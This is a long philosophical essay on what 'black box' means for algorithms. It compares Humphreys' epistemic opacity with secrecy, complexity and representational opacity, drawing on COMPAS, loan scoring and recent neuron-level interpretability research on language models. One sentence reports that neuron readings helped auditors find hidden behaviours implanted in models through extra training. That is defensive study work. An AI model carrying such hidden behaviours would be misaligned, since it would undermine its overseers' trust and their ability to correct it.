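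The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. She counts COMPAS as a black box only because it is proprietary. Experts designed it with the help of surveys and without a standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company published it. So we can't infer from the label "black box" how complex COMPAS is, or even whether it learned from data.

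Secrecy can be a worse obstacle than complexity. Rudin points out that if a model is complicated but public, outsiders at least know which variables it uses and what form it has. If it is simple but secret, they may not even be able to try inputs on it. Reporters at ProPublica built a model to imitate COMPAS, found that it depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Two models can give nearly the same scores while using different information, so even a good imitation could not show whether COMPAS itself uses race.

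Loomis did not know all the relevant elements of the scoring, so it was opaque to him under Humphreys' 2009 definition. But it was not essentially opaque to him, because nothing in human nature prevented him from learning the formula, and a court order could have been enough to let him see it. The scoring is probably not opaque to the company's own analysts. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and many judges may be unaware of this. The scoring is opaque on this point to judges who don't know about the omission, but one sentence of documentation could inform them.

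Rudin thinks companies that keep their models secret also have a reason to make them complicated, because competitors might work out a very simple formula from its results. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If people enter 1% of them wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Technical illiteracy is a different obstacle, since someone can have a program's entire code and be unable to read it. Chesterman calls systems that only specialists can understand "complex", and notes that governments and judges routinely deal with them by consulting experts. His term is easily confused with Rudin's "complicated", which she uses for models that even experts cannot follow. Anyone who hears that a system is too complex to understand should therefore ask whether that means too complex for laypeople or for experts as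 well.

If knowing an element of a program takes more than looking at it, the program is opaque in Humphreys' sense to a reader who cannot program, until that reader learns enough. Hiring an expert removes the opacity only if the expert passes on all the relevant elements, and a report that the program works correctly is not enough. One commenter on Schliesser's June 2026 essay complained that people often confuse transparency for debugging with transparency for users. Developers can often follow how a program reached its result without being able to describe it in a way most people could understand.

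### Too complex for anyone

Burrell traced the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between algorithms, which optimize over a very large number of dimensions at once, and people, who reason on a smaller scale and look for meaning. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of AI in medicine, calls this "cognitive mismatch". In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) calls opacity that affects experts as well as users "standard", because it is what people usually mean by black box AI. Standard opacity concerns what experts can find out, even after research, and not only what they know now. Müller contrasts it with "shallow" opacity, as when a bank tells a customer that "the system has decided" although the bank could find out why if it wanted to.

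*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) adopts the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity. A network has training opacity if experts cannot explain how, in general, the training data led to its weights. It has inference opacity if they cannot explain why, in general, it predicts a certain output from a certain input. Training is hard to follow partly because small changes to the data, or even to the order of the examples, can change the result. Inference is hard to follow because a diagnostic system may contain millions of weights, far more than a doctor can keep in mind.

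Training a network and running it are separate processes, so one can be opaque under Humphreys' definition when the other is not. Suppose a computer trains a network with only ten weights on ten million examples. A person could check any single prediction on paper but could not follow the training.

People have trouble following both in a large language model. Schliesser wrote in June 2026 that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind such a model's output in real time, and that they may not always be able to do so afterwards. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes every system based on neural networks as opaque both in practice and in principle. This claim is much stronger, because better tools could not make a system transparent if it is opaque in principle.

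Complexity is the meaning of "black box" closest to epistemic opacity, but the emphasis is different. Humphreys was mainly concerned with computations that have too many steps for people to check. Burrell's mismatch is about whether the steps make sense to people, so someone who checked every step might still not understand the computation.

The computer scientist Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, rejects the idea that some systems are inevitably black boxes. He argues that people can understand any software through its design and purpose, and by studying its inputs, outputs and effects. Somebody also decided that the software was fit for use and must have had reasons. For example, an advertising company may find it hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but it can tell whether the system is profitable. Kroll regards the missing explanation as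 a design choice.

Much of this is compatible with Humphreys. One unknown relevant element is enough to make a process opaque, so a system can be opaque without being, in Kroll's phrase, "wholly inscrutable". People can also know a system's purpose and record without knowing its steps. Kroll's further claim that people can always examine and explain the mechanism is harder to reconcile with what Schliesser reports about language models. But Kroll is right that "it is a black box" can serve as an excuse, for example when a bank says it about software the bank chose to buy.

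People often use the phrase to make a political complaint as well. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) observes that "black box" is both a diagnosis (nobody knows how the system works) and a criticism (the public cannot scrutinize it). Humphreys' definition covers only the diagnosis. Someone could accept that an algorithm is opaque but deny that the public is entitled to see inside it.

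Müller's "deep opacity" differs from Humphreys' opacity more than the name suggests. It arises when analysts cannot possibly know what a system might do, and the main example is a collection of personal data. An expert can say what a particular method reveals about the people in it, but not what a future method will reveal or what will emerge when someone combines the data with another collection. An analyst could therefore know every step of every analysis run so far, and so face no opacity in Humphreys' sense, while the data remained deeply opaque.

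The phrase "cannot possibly" also seems too strong, because Müller describes a way to limit the problem. Suppose everyone who answers a sensitive yes-or-no question first tosses a coin, then tells the truth on heads and answers at random on tails. If 40% of the answers are "yes", the true share is about 30%, since half of 30% plus half of 50% is 40%. But no future analysis of these answers alone could show whether a particular person's "yes" was true.

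### Explaining one decision to one person

Hatherley and colleagues quote Joseph Wadden's definition, on which a black box problem exists when neither the patient nor the people providing the care can currently understand the reasons for an AI system's decision, because they cannot understand the system itself. This is closer in form to Humphreys' definition than most popular accounts are, since it mentions both agents and a time. But Wadden fixes the agents in advance as the patient and the care providers. If the manufacturer's engineers understand a system perfectly and nobody at the hospital does, Wadden would call it a black box without qualification, whereas Humphreys would call it opaque to the people at the hospital and transparent to the engineers.

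Wadden also asks for reasons, whereas Humphreys asks for all the relevant elements, and a person can have the reasons without having all the elements. Rudin imagines a bank that refuses a loan if an applicant meets any one of a list of conditions, such as having a recent missed payment together with a high share of accounts in arrears. The list might contain hundreds of conditions, but the bank has to show a rejected applicant only the one she met, because it was enough on its own. Whether the process is still opaque to her depends on whether the other conditions are relevant. They are irrelevant if she wants to know why the bank refused her, but they matter if she wants to know whether it would have treated someone else the same way.

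Hatherley and colleagues argue that the black box problem is several problems, some technical and some ethical, which no single method can solve. They list four technical tasks, taken from Riccardo Guidotti and co-authors: explaining a model as a whole, explaining a particular output, inspecting a particular property of the model, and building a transparent model that performs as well as a black box. They take three ethical problems from Maya Krishnan. Doctors who do not understand how a system reached its recommendation may not be justified in accepting it, may fail to notice bias, and may have no rational way to resolve a disagreement with it.

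Only some responses to the black box problem concern opacity in Humphreys' sense. Explaining a model or one of its outputs, or inspecting one of its properties, gives people knowledge they lacked, but building a transparent substitute doesn't help them understand how the original model works.

Ethical concerns can also remain after the opacity is removed. Rudin presents a three-rule model that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Machine learning produced these rules, but a judge can check them in seconds. The judge still has to decide whether it is fair to treat young men differently from young women. Conversely, Hatherley and colleagues think hospitals can reduce some ethical problems without solving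 the technical ones, for instance by telling doctors how reliable a system is.

Müller connects the two sides through justification. He writes that people who ask why a bank rejected their application want reasons that justify the decision, not just its causes. He therefore welcomes Durán and Formanek's version of the definition, in which the relevant elements are the steps of a justification. But Durán and Formanek were concerned with the justification for believing a result. An applicant might accept that the program calculated her score correctly and still ask what entitles the bank to decide on that basis.

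### When the analyst keeps the box shut

For Mario Bunge, a black box was something an analyst chose to use. He defined it as "a fiction representing a set of concrete systems" (quoted in *Public Constitutional AI*, 2024).

Meskhidze (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?*, finds the same practice in cosmology. Observations of the large-scale structure of the universe have become so precise that cosmologists can no longer run all the simulations needed to interpret them, and they have turned to machine learning to save computation. This raises the question of how an algorithm widely called a black box could help anyone understand the universe.

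According to the summary in *Annotated bibliography* (2023), Meskhidze first distinguishes black boxes from black-boxing, which she calls the "method of ignoration". Scientists using this method deliberately ignore details of a model that seem irrelevant to their purpose. She argues that machine learning can provide understanding when cosmologists use it this way to study statistical relations that emerge in their simulations. Doboszewski and Elder explain in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that this understanding depends on the simulations, which already contain background knowledge about how cosmic structure forms.

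Black-boxing does not imply opacity. An engineer can ignore the circuit of an amplifier she designed herself, while a cosmologist who ignores the inside of a neural network might not be able to follow it anyway. Oddly, under Humphreys' definition, not knowing the network's details does not make the process opaque to the cosmologist if they really do not matter, because they are then not epistemically relevant. But the cosmologist may find it hard to tell whether they matter without examining them.

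### Where the descriptions come apart

The verdicts below use the weaker definition of 2009, and each holds only for the agent named in its row.

| System | Agent | Epistemically opaque? | Black box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, a secret but apparently simple score | The defendant | Yes | Yes, because it is secret |
| COMPAS | The owner's analysts | Probably not | Probably not |
| A climate model with published code | A climate scientist | Yes | No, on a narrow reading |
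| A large neural network | The engineers who trained it | Yes | Yes, because it is too complex |
| Kathrin Passig's 2008 program for spotting spammers | Passig | No | No |
| An amplifier whose circuit the user ignores | The engineer who designed it | No | Yes, by choice |

Both descriptions fit COMPAS for the defendant, but neither would if the company published a simple formula and the defendant learned it. The conclusion about the owner's analysts assumes that the relevant elements are the factors and how much each contributes to the score, and that someone at the company still knows them. Weizenbaum thought this second assumption was often false for large programs.

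The climate model is the least certain case. A run is opaque to the scientist because nobody can check all the computations. But the code is public, the scientist has the training to read it, and people wrote its rules to represent physical processes. If a black box is something whose workings nobody can explain, the model is not one. Doboszewski and Elder use the term more broadly and count models as black boxes when their complexity is beyond human comprehension. They also quote the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who argues that even the developers of climate models do not always fully understand which features account for a model's successes and failures. The "no" in the table is therefore safer if the scientist wants to know how the model produced a figure than if she wants to know why it matches the real climate.

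The engineers who trained the neural network do not know all the relevant elements of a run, even though they have the code, the weights and the necessary skills. Their problem is therefore neither secrecy nor illiteracy. A customer who uses the network through a company's website also faces secrecy. Another commenter on Schliesser's essay, who works in operations research, notes that companies add further software around a language model and can change it without telling users. Publishing everything would remove the secrecy for the customer, but the engineers would learn nothing new from it.

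Passig could justify each step of her program, so neither description fits in her case. Both would fit in the case of someone whose account the program flagged and who had never seen the code. The amplifier is a black box only because the engineer chose to treat it as one, and she could change her mind at any time.

### Zednik's loan example

The philosopher Carlos Zednik makes the best case for treating the Black Box problem and epistemic opacity as the same thing. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, he places opacity at "the heart" of the problem and uses Humphreys' definition to analyse it. This makes the various meanings of "black box" easier to relate, because the defendant, the untrained user and the engineer face different obstacles but each lacks knowledge of something that matters to them.

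Humphreys left open which elements are relevant, and Zednik decides this by asking what each agent needs to explain. An element may be a computational step or a change in the system's state. It is relevant if it is "known to the agent" and the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output. Taken literally, this would make opacity impossible, since no agent could fail to know a relevant element. Zednik presumably means an element that the agent could cite after learning about it.

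The example is a bank that uses machine learning to assess loan applications. The system learned from earlier customers' income, age, address and repayment history, and it gives a new applicant a risk value of 0.794. Zednik borrows a list of roles from Richard Tomsett and colleagues, and a set of questions from the neuroscientist David Marr, who used them to explain vision. In the table, the "what" question is about which outputs follow from which inputs, and the "why" question is about how these relate to facts about the world. The "how" question is about the program that connects them, and the "where" question is about the hardware that runs it.

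| Person | Main question | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Teller who enters the data | What | That a date of birth begins with the year and ends with the day |
| Employee who decides on the loan | Why | That 0.794 means a relatively high risk |
| Applicant | Why | Which factors counted, such as a low income |
| Earlier customer | Why | Which of their personal data the bank used in training |
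| Regulator | Why | Whether the system associates a foreign birthplace with high risk |
| Engineer | How and where | Which internal variables lead from input to output, and where the hardware processes them |

A teller who enters the date in the wrong order gets a meaningless result, and knowing the weights would not help. Individual weights may not help the engineer much either. Zednik supposes that the system has learned a category that roughly corresponds to being foolhardy, and has put an applicant in it because she once fell victim to a Ponzi scheme. To change how the system treats applicants like her, the engineer needs to know about the category and how it affects the risk value.

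Zednik describes an experiment in which Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues looked for elements of this kind. They studied networks that read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) from left to right. A network might work out each bracket when it closes, in which case it should represent −1 after reading the 3. Or it might keep a running total, reversing signs where necessary, and should then represent 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at that point. The researchers trained a second network to read these intermediate values from the first one's internal activity, and the results fitted the running total better. They did not need to give a meaning to each weight to learn something about how the network calculates.

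Zednik's account changes Humphreys' definition in three ways. Zednik's quotation replaces Humphreys' word "process" with "[system]", so the definition now applies to a trained network as well as to a single run. Zednik's solution requires knowledge of an appropriate set of elements, whereas Humphreys required knowledge of all the relevant ones. Finally, Humphreys tied essential opacity to the agent's nature, but Zednik treats the impossibility of knowing the elements as practical, a result of limited time, money and computing power.

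Zednik's account also changes the popular idea of a black box. It counts the loan system as transparent to a teller who knows how to enter the data and which output to pass on, though most such tellers would still call it a black box. The same system can be opaque to an engineer who knows far more about it, because the engineer has more to explain. Zednik also concludes that several of these people need to look at the facts the system's inputs and outputs represent, and do not need to look inside it at all. This is sensible, but it abandons the picture of a closed box that gave the problem its name. Zednik illustrates his conclusion with a probably apocryphal story about a network that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones but had really learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. For an officer deciding whether to fire, the important fact is that the network responds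 to the weather.

So Zednik replaces a loose concept with a more exact one, rather than discovering that people had Humphreys' concept in mind all along. Philosophers, following Rudolf Carnap, call this explication. Zednik more or less admits he is doing this when he says that Humphreys' undefined term can be fleshed out "in a way that suits current purposes". An explication does not have to agree with ordinary usage everywhere, and this one is useful in practice because anyone who complains about a black box has to say who needs to know what.

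The new concept leaves out why the person does not know, which Burrell's classification was meant to distinguish. Loomis and an engineer who cannot explain a neural network both lack knowledge of relevant elements. The analytic techniques that Zednik discusses might help the engineer, who can examine the network and try inputs on it. They would not have helped Loomis unless he had first gained access to COMPAS.

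## Judging a neural network whose every number can be read

Some developers publish the weights of their language models, so anyone can download one, look up any number in it and log every operation it performs. Engineers who do this still call the model a black box, although nothing about the run is secret and they have the skills to read it. One difficulty is that a run has far more steps than anyone can follow. Another, easily confused with the first, is that people may not know what a given step means. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) describes the second difficulty: "We understand the math of the trained network exactly", but not why those operations lead to the behaviour people see.

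### Exclusive-or and a language model

In a small enough network, neither difficulty arises. The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network with two intermediate units can compute it like this:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
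| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These four rows cover every possible input, so a person can check the whole network in a minute or two. The units also have clear meanings. h₁ counts how many inputs are 1, and h₂ is 1 only when both are. The output is the count, minus two if both inputs are 1.

The meanings of h₁ and h₂ depend on the weights as well as on the function the network computes. Suppose instead that h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂. This network gives the same four answers, but now h₁ detects when only the first input is 1, and h₂ detects when only the second is 1. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell which network produced them.

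Anyone can read any weight in a language model with 7 billion weights, but nobody can read all of them, since reading them aloud at one per second would take more than 220 years. Checking the model's computation by hand would take even longer. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For each token, the computer multiplies nearly every weight by some number and adds the product to a running total, which makes about two operations per weight, or 14 billion in all. At one operation a second, a person would need over 440 years to check a single token and about 89,000 years to check a reply of 200 tokens.

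If everyone on Earth shared the fourteen billion operations, each person would do fewer than two, and the arithmetic for one fragment might take an afternoon, allowing for calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. People would then know that the computer had added and multiplied correctly, but they would have no better idea why the model had written "Paris" and not "London".

Either difficulty can occur without the other. The simulation of the heated rod has 100,000 updates, too many for the engineer to check by Friday, but she knows every number is a temperature. With a network of only ten weights, a person can work through any prediction on paper, yet the intermediate values may not correspond to anything she has a word for. A large language model presents both difficulties, and a longer life would only give a person enough time to check the steps.

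### Humphreys on representations that machines build

Humphreys turned to the problem of meaning in his later work. *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (Alvarado and Humphreys, 2017) introduced the term "representational opacity" for it. A system is representationally opaque if its internal states do not correspond to concepts that people can interpret. In a passage quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Alvarado and Humphreys describe such states as having features that "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", and ask whether people might never be able to know some of them.

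Humphreys later applied the term to deep neural networks. He wrote in 2020 that people build the hardware and choose the general layout, but the details of the internal representations are "constructed by the computer, not by humans". He thought these representations might refer to aspects of reality that people are not used to and perhaps cannot interpret. He also used the term for people's ignorance of how a network arrives at its representations during training.

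Humphreys called the representations implicit and distributed. A representation is implicit if a person has to calculate or infer what it refers to. It is distributed if many units share in representing one feature, while each unit helps to represent many features. For example, let s be how strongly a passage concerns ships and t how strongly it concerns trains, and suppose that one unit holds s + t and another holds s − t. If the units read 4 and 2, then s = (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and t = (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so the passage is mostly about ships. Neither unit is about ships alone, so a person needs to know the rule to work this out. Humphreys complained that for deep networks people often do not know the rule. Most scientific models are "local" by comparison. In the pendulum equation, for example, L stands only for the length.

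*Epistemic Control* illustrates the change with psychiatry. Traditionally, a psychiatrist helps choose which features of a brain scan the program uses, such as the thickness of the cortex. A network can construct its own features instead. The computer moves a small grid of weights, learned in training, across the image and calculates a weighted sum at each position. The resulting features may predict a diagnosis well but match nothing in psychiatry.

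Representational opacity falls under Humphreys' 2009 definition if what a state represents counts as an epistemically relevant element, but Humphreys' wording leaves open whether it does.

It still seems better to treat representational opacity as a second concept. The 2009 definition is about processes, but the list of numbers that a network has computed and stored for a word can be uninterpretable even when nothing is running. The two concepts also differ under Durán and Formanek's version of the definition, in which the relevant elements are the steps of a justification. Someone who spent 440 years checking could confirm that every operation follows from the ones before it, and so that the output follows from the input and the weights, without learning what any unit represents. She would be in a worse position than Beisbart's Susan, who knows what the variables in her climate model stand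 for.

All of this assumes that there is something to interpret. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that these models represent only in an idealized sense, not part by part as some scientific models do. If that is right, the question of what a particular unit stands for may sometimes have no answer, and in that case a person who cannot answer it is not missing any knowledge. Whether a network's units have meanings that people can find is partly an empirical question, and researchers have recently learned a good deal about it.

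### Algorithm, code and run

Someone who has a language model's weights may know a great deal about it in one respect and little in another. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data involved.

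Most of Creel's examples come from ordinary scientific software. Climate modellers lose functional transparency when they add "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey lacked structural transparency. They calculated the same quantities with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, and the comparison revealed previously unknown coding errors. Run transparency matters for telescopes that fly on balloons, because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the data, which no one could discover by reading the program.

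A downloadable language model is fairly transparent in its code and its runs. The code can be short, since it repeats the same few kinds of operation in layer after layer, and the user can log everything that happens during a run. The model falls short on functional transparency. Creel points out that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that guides training and one that training produces. Engineers know the first because they chose it. With the second, they could in principle trace how every neuron responds to a new image and predict how the network will classify it, but they still would not know why it classifies images successfully or how much each neuron contributed.

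A language model is therefore almost the opposite of a climate model, which has a lot of code but uses variables whose meanings people chose.

Creel also criticizes Humphreys for concentrating on the steps that lead from one input to one output. A person might follow one unusually simple path through a program, such as one that stops at once with an error message, but this would not make the whole program transparent. The objection hardly matters for the exclusive-or network, which has only four paths. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten fragments. Someone who had checked one run would know very little about the others unless she also understood how the parts of the network work together.

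### How a network learns and what it learns

The philosopher Florian Boge divides the problem differently, into two "dimensions" of opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes these as how a deep neural network learns and what it learns. People may not know how training changes the weights, or which features of the data the trained network relies on.

An experiment in particle physics shows why the second question matters. Physicists usually turn raw measurements, such as the momentum of a particle track, into more informative quantities, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it could reach the detector. In 2014, Baldi and colleagues trained deep networks on simulated collisions, some with these constructed quantities and some without. Other learning methods did much worse without them, but the deep networks lost only a little accuracy. Baldi and colleagues concluded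 that the deep networks were extracting the same information from the raw measurements by themselves. People already knew which quantities to look for in this case, but they might not in a search for unknown particles.

People can sometimes find out what a network has learned without reading its weights. Chang and colleagues (2018) studied networks that had to pick out signs of a hypothetical new particle. They adjusted the data so that one physical quantity no longer carried any information, then checked how much performance dropped. For one version of the particle, removing the information about mass was enough to reduce the network to guessing. For another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off. These tests identified what the networks relied on, but not how training had produced their weights.

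Boge holds that opacity about what a network has learned has no counterpart in ordinary simulations, because scientists decide what a simulation's variables stand for before running it. This may be slightly too strong, since Winsberg points out that climate modellers do not always know why a model succeeds. But the modellers fail to understand a model that people wrote, rather than patterns that a computer found in data.

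Anders Søgaard, whose distinction between inference opacity and training opacity came up earlier in connection with medical AI, also asks which properties of a network cause each kind. Søgaard proposes adding one property to a model simple enough for anyone to understand, then checking whether people can still understand it. A small decision tree, a series of nested yes-or-no questions, stays clear when the questions concern continuous quantities such as height. People can no longer follow it when it has a million nested questions, so size is enough to make inference opaque.

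A model can be large without its training being opaque. In some simple statistical models, each parameter is a frequency in the data, so a person can calculate any one of them, however many there are. In a neural network, the order of the examples also matters, because the effect of each example depends on the weights at the time the computer reaches it.

Søgaard traces each kind of opacity to a single property, so the weights' lack of defined meanings, another property on Søgaard's list, does not by itself make inference opaque. Humphreys would presumably disagree. The disagreement seems to be about what counts as explaining why a network gave a certain output. For the network with ten weights, a person can redo the calculation and point to the numbers that made the difference. If that is enough, only size prevents a person from explaining a larger network's output in the same way. But a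 small network can also be opaque if the person has to say what the numbers stand for. Søgaard remarks in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that in a sense these networks "are not opaque at all".

| What people do not know | Does it happen with ordinary simulations? |
|---|---|
| Which algorithm the program carries out | Yes, as in climate models with many local fixes |
| How the code carries it out | Yes, as in large cosmology packages |
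| What happened in a particular run | Yes, as when cosmic rays corrupt data |
| Why, in general, an input leads to an output | Yes, if the program is large enough |
| How training led to the weights | Not strictly, though the history of fixes to an old program can be as hard to reconstruct |
| Which features of the data the system has learned to use | No, according to Boge |
| What the internal states represent | Seldom, because people usually choose the variables |

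The first four rows would be familiar to Humphreys' simulation scientists. The last three are where a neural network is most likely to cause problems that a simulation does not, and the last two concern meaning. An inspector who has a language model's weights therefore needs to know how much researchers can now say about what its parts represent.

### What researchers can now read

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks, often by looking at neurons, which in a language model are the units in its MLP layers. Early on, they found neurons that matched recognizable concepts, but also "polysemantic" neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things. The most famous, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it stores unrelated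 concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons, a bit like the two units that share ships and trains.

Many researchers therefore stopped reading neurons directly. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activity using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to name than neurons, but they describe the model only approximately, so an inspector who relies on them also has to trust the second network.

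In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, meaning roughly that explaining what a model does takes no more neurons than features. They used gradients (rates of change like those that guide training) to trace which neurons influence an output. This leaves fewer steps for a person to examine, but someone still has to work out what the neurons mean.

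*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that he and others had misread the evidence from polysemantic neurons, some of which he had helped discover. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand about 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

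Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one and added the others step by step. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination looks arbitrary in the finished neuron, but less so to someone who has followed its training.

He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron in the audit responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Depending on how strict the judge is, that might count as one job or several. The tools and the models have also changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress on any one model.

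If Cammarata's result holds up, most of the representations that the computer built in this model correspond to concepts people have, which counts against the representational opacity Humphreys feared. The process could still be opaque under the 2009 definition, because a single relevant pole that no one understands is enough to make it so. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 such poles. The audit also doesn't shorten the calculation, since a neuron takes the same number of operations whether or not it has a clear label.

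A network's design can also affect how readable it is. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. For this network at least, much of the difficulty was due to choices that engineers could change. This is less useful to someone who has to judge the original version, because the readable network is a different one.

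In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted neurons by what they contribute when they fire, whereas most earlier researchers looked at what makes them fire. Each neuron adds a × v to a list of numbers that the layers pass along, where a is its activation, which changes from one text to the next, and v is a fixed list of weights.

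One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron contributes the name "John". The automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap tested their readings of neurons by switching the neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes the neurons easier to interpret, and researchers don't have to work out a new vocabulary for every layer.

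They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so facts are distributed, as Humphreys said. But they also found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. A representation can therefore be distributed and still readable, although an inspector has to read many neurons.

The readings also have some practical value. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviours in models given additional training. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

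*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examines larger patterns of activity, using a technique that picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The technique revealed intermediate reasoning that did not appear in the model's output. But it lets us interpret only part of the computation, because these concepts sit on top of what the paper calls "a much larger volume of automatic processing".

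But a convincing label can be wrong. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had not corrected for the many comparisons they were making. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that AI researchers face the same problem. Several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is. An inspector given a list of labelled neurons could ask whether the same method would have labelled an untrained model's neurons too.

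Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested their labels more strictly. They worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that activates only some of its parts, called experts, for each fragment of text. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison because a description such as "Colorado" rules out most random passages. A harder test showed that the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what these neurons do. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

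The same study also addresses the number of steps. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. A person who wants to know roughly why the model produced a fragment might therefore be able to ignore most of its neurons. Strictly speaking, she would be examining a slightly different process, as San Pedro's physicist did with the simplified pendulum. The neurons she ignores still operate in the original model and may matter in the case she has to judge.

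For large models, this saving seems smaller than it looks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply dated 28 November, reports how many neurons 23 open models needed for each fragment, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families tested that don't use a mixture of experts, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

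An inspector who spent one second on each of those 286,000 neurons would need about 79 hours for a single fragment. That is far less than 440 years, even though the model is almost four times the size of the one in the earlier example. But she would only be reading labels. Each activation results from thousands of multiplications, and she would have to trust that the computer had done them correctly.

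## Telling pragmatic opacity from ontological opacity

A process is pragmatically opaque when following it would take more resources than someone can or will commit. It is ontologically opaque when something in the process itself prevents anyone from following it, however many resources they have. The distinction comes from a March 2026 essay by Schliesser, who calls the ignorance behind epistemic opacity "pragmatic in character" but allows that it might be ontological instead.

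In a June essay, Schliesser set the question aside. The version on the blog Crooked Timber contrasts a pragmatic weighing of costs and benefits with "features of physical reality". His Substack version has "ontological features" in the same place, so he apparently means the same thing by both phrases.

Schliesser had earlier written, in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, that the inability to follow a computation "can be practical or in principle". This is close to the later distinction, but "in principle" covers more than "ontological". For example, one might say that nobody can keep a billion numbers in mind, even in principle, but that is a limit of people, and the numbers themselves may be ordinary.

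### Why Humphreys' pair does not match

It is tempting to treat Humphreys' weaker definition as pragmatic opacity and his essential opacity as the ontological kind. Neither match works.

The weaker definition does not specify why the agent lacks knowledge, so it applies both when an engineer has not bothered to read a short log and when nobody could ever follow the process. In essential opacity, the agent lacks knowledge because of its own nature. A different agent might be able to follow the same process, so the opacity does not have to come from the process.

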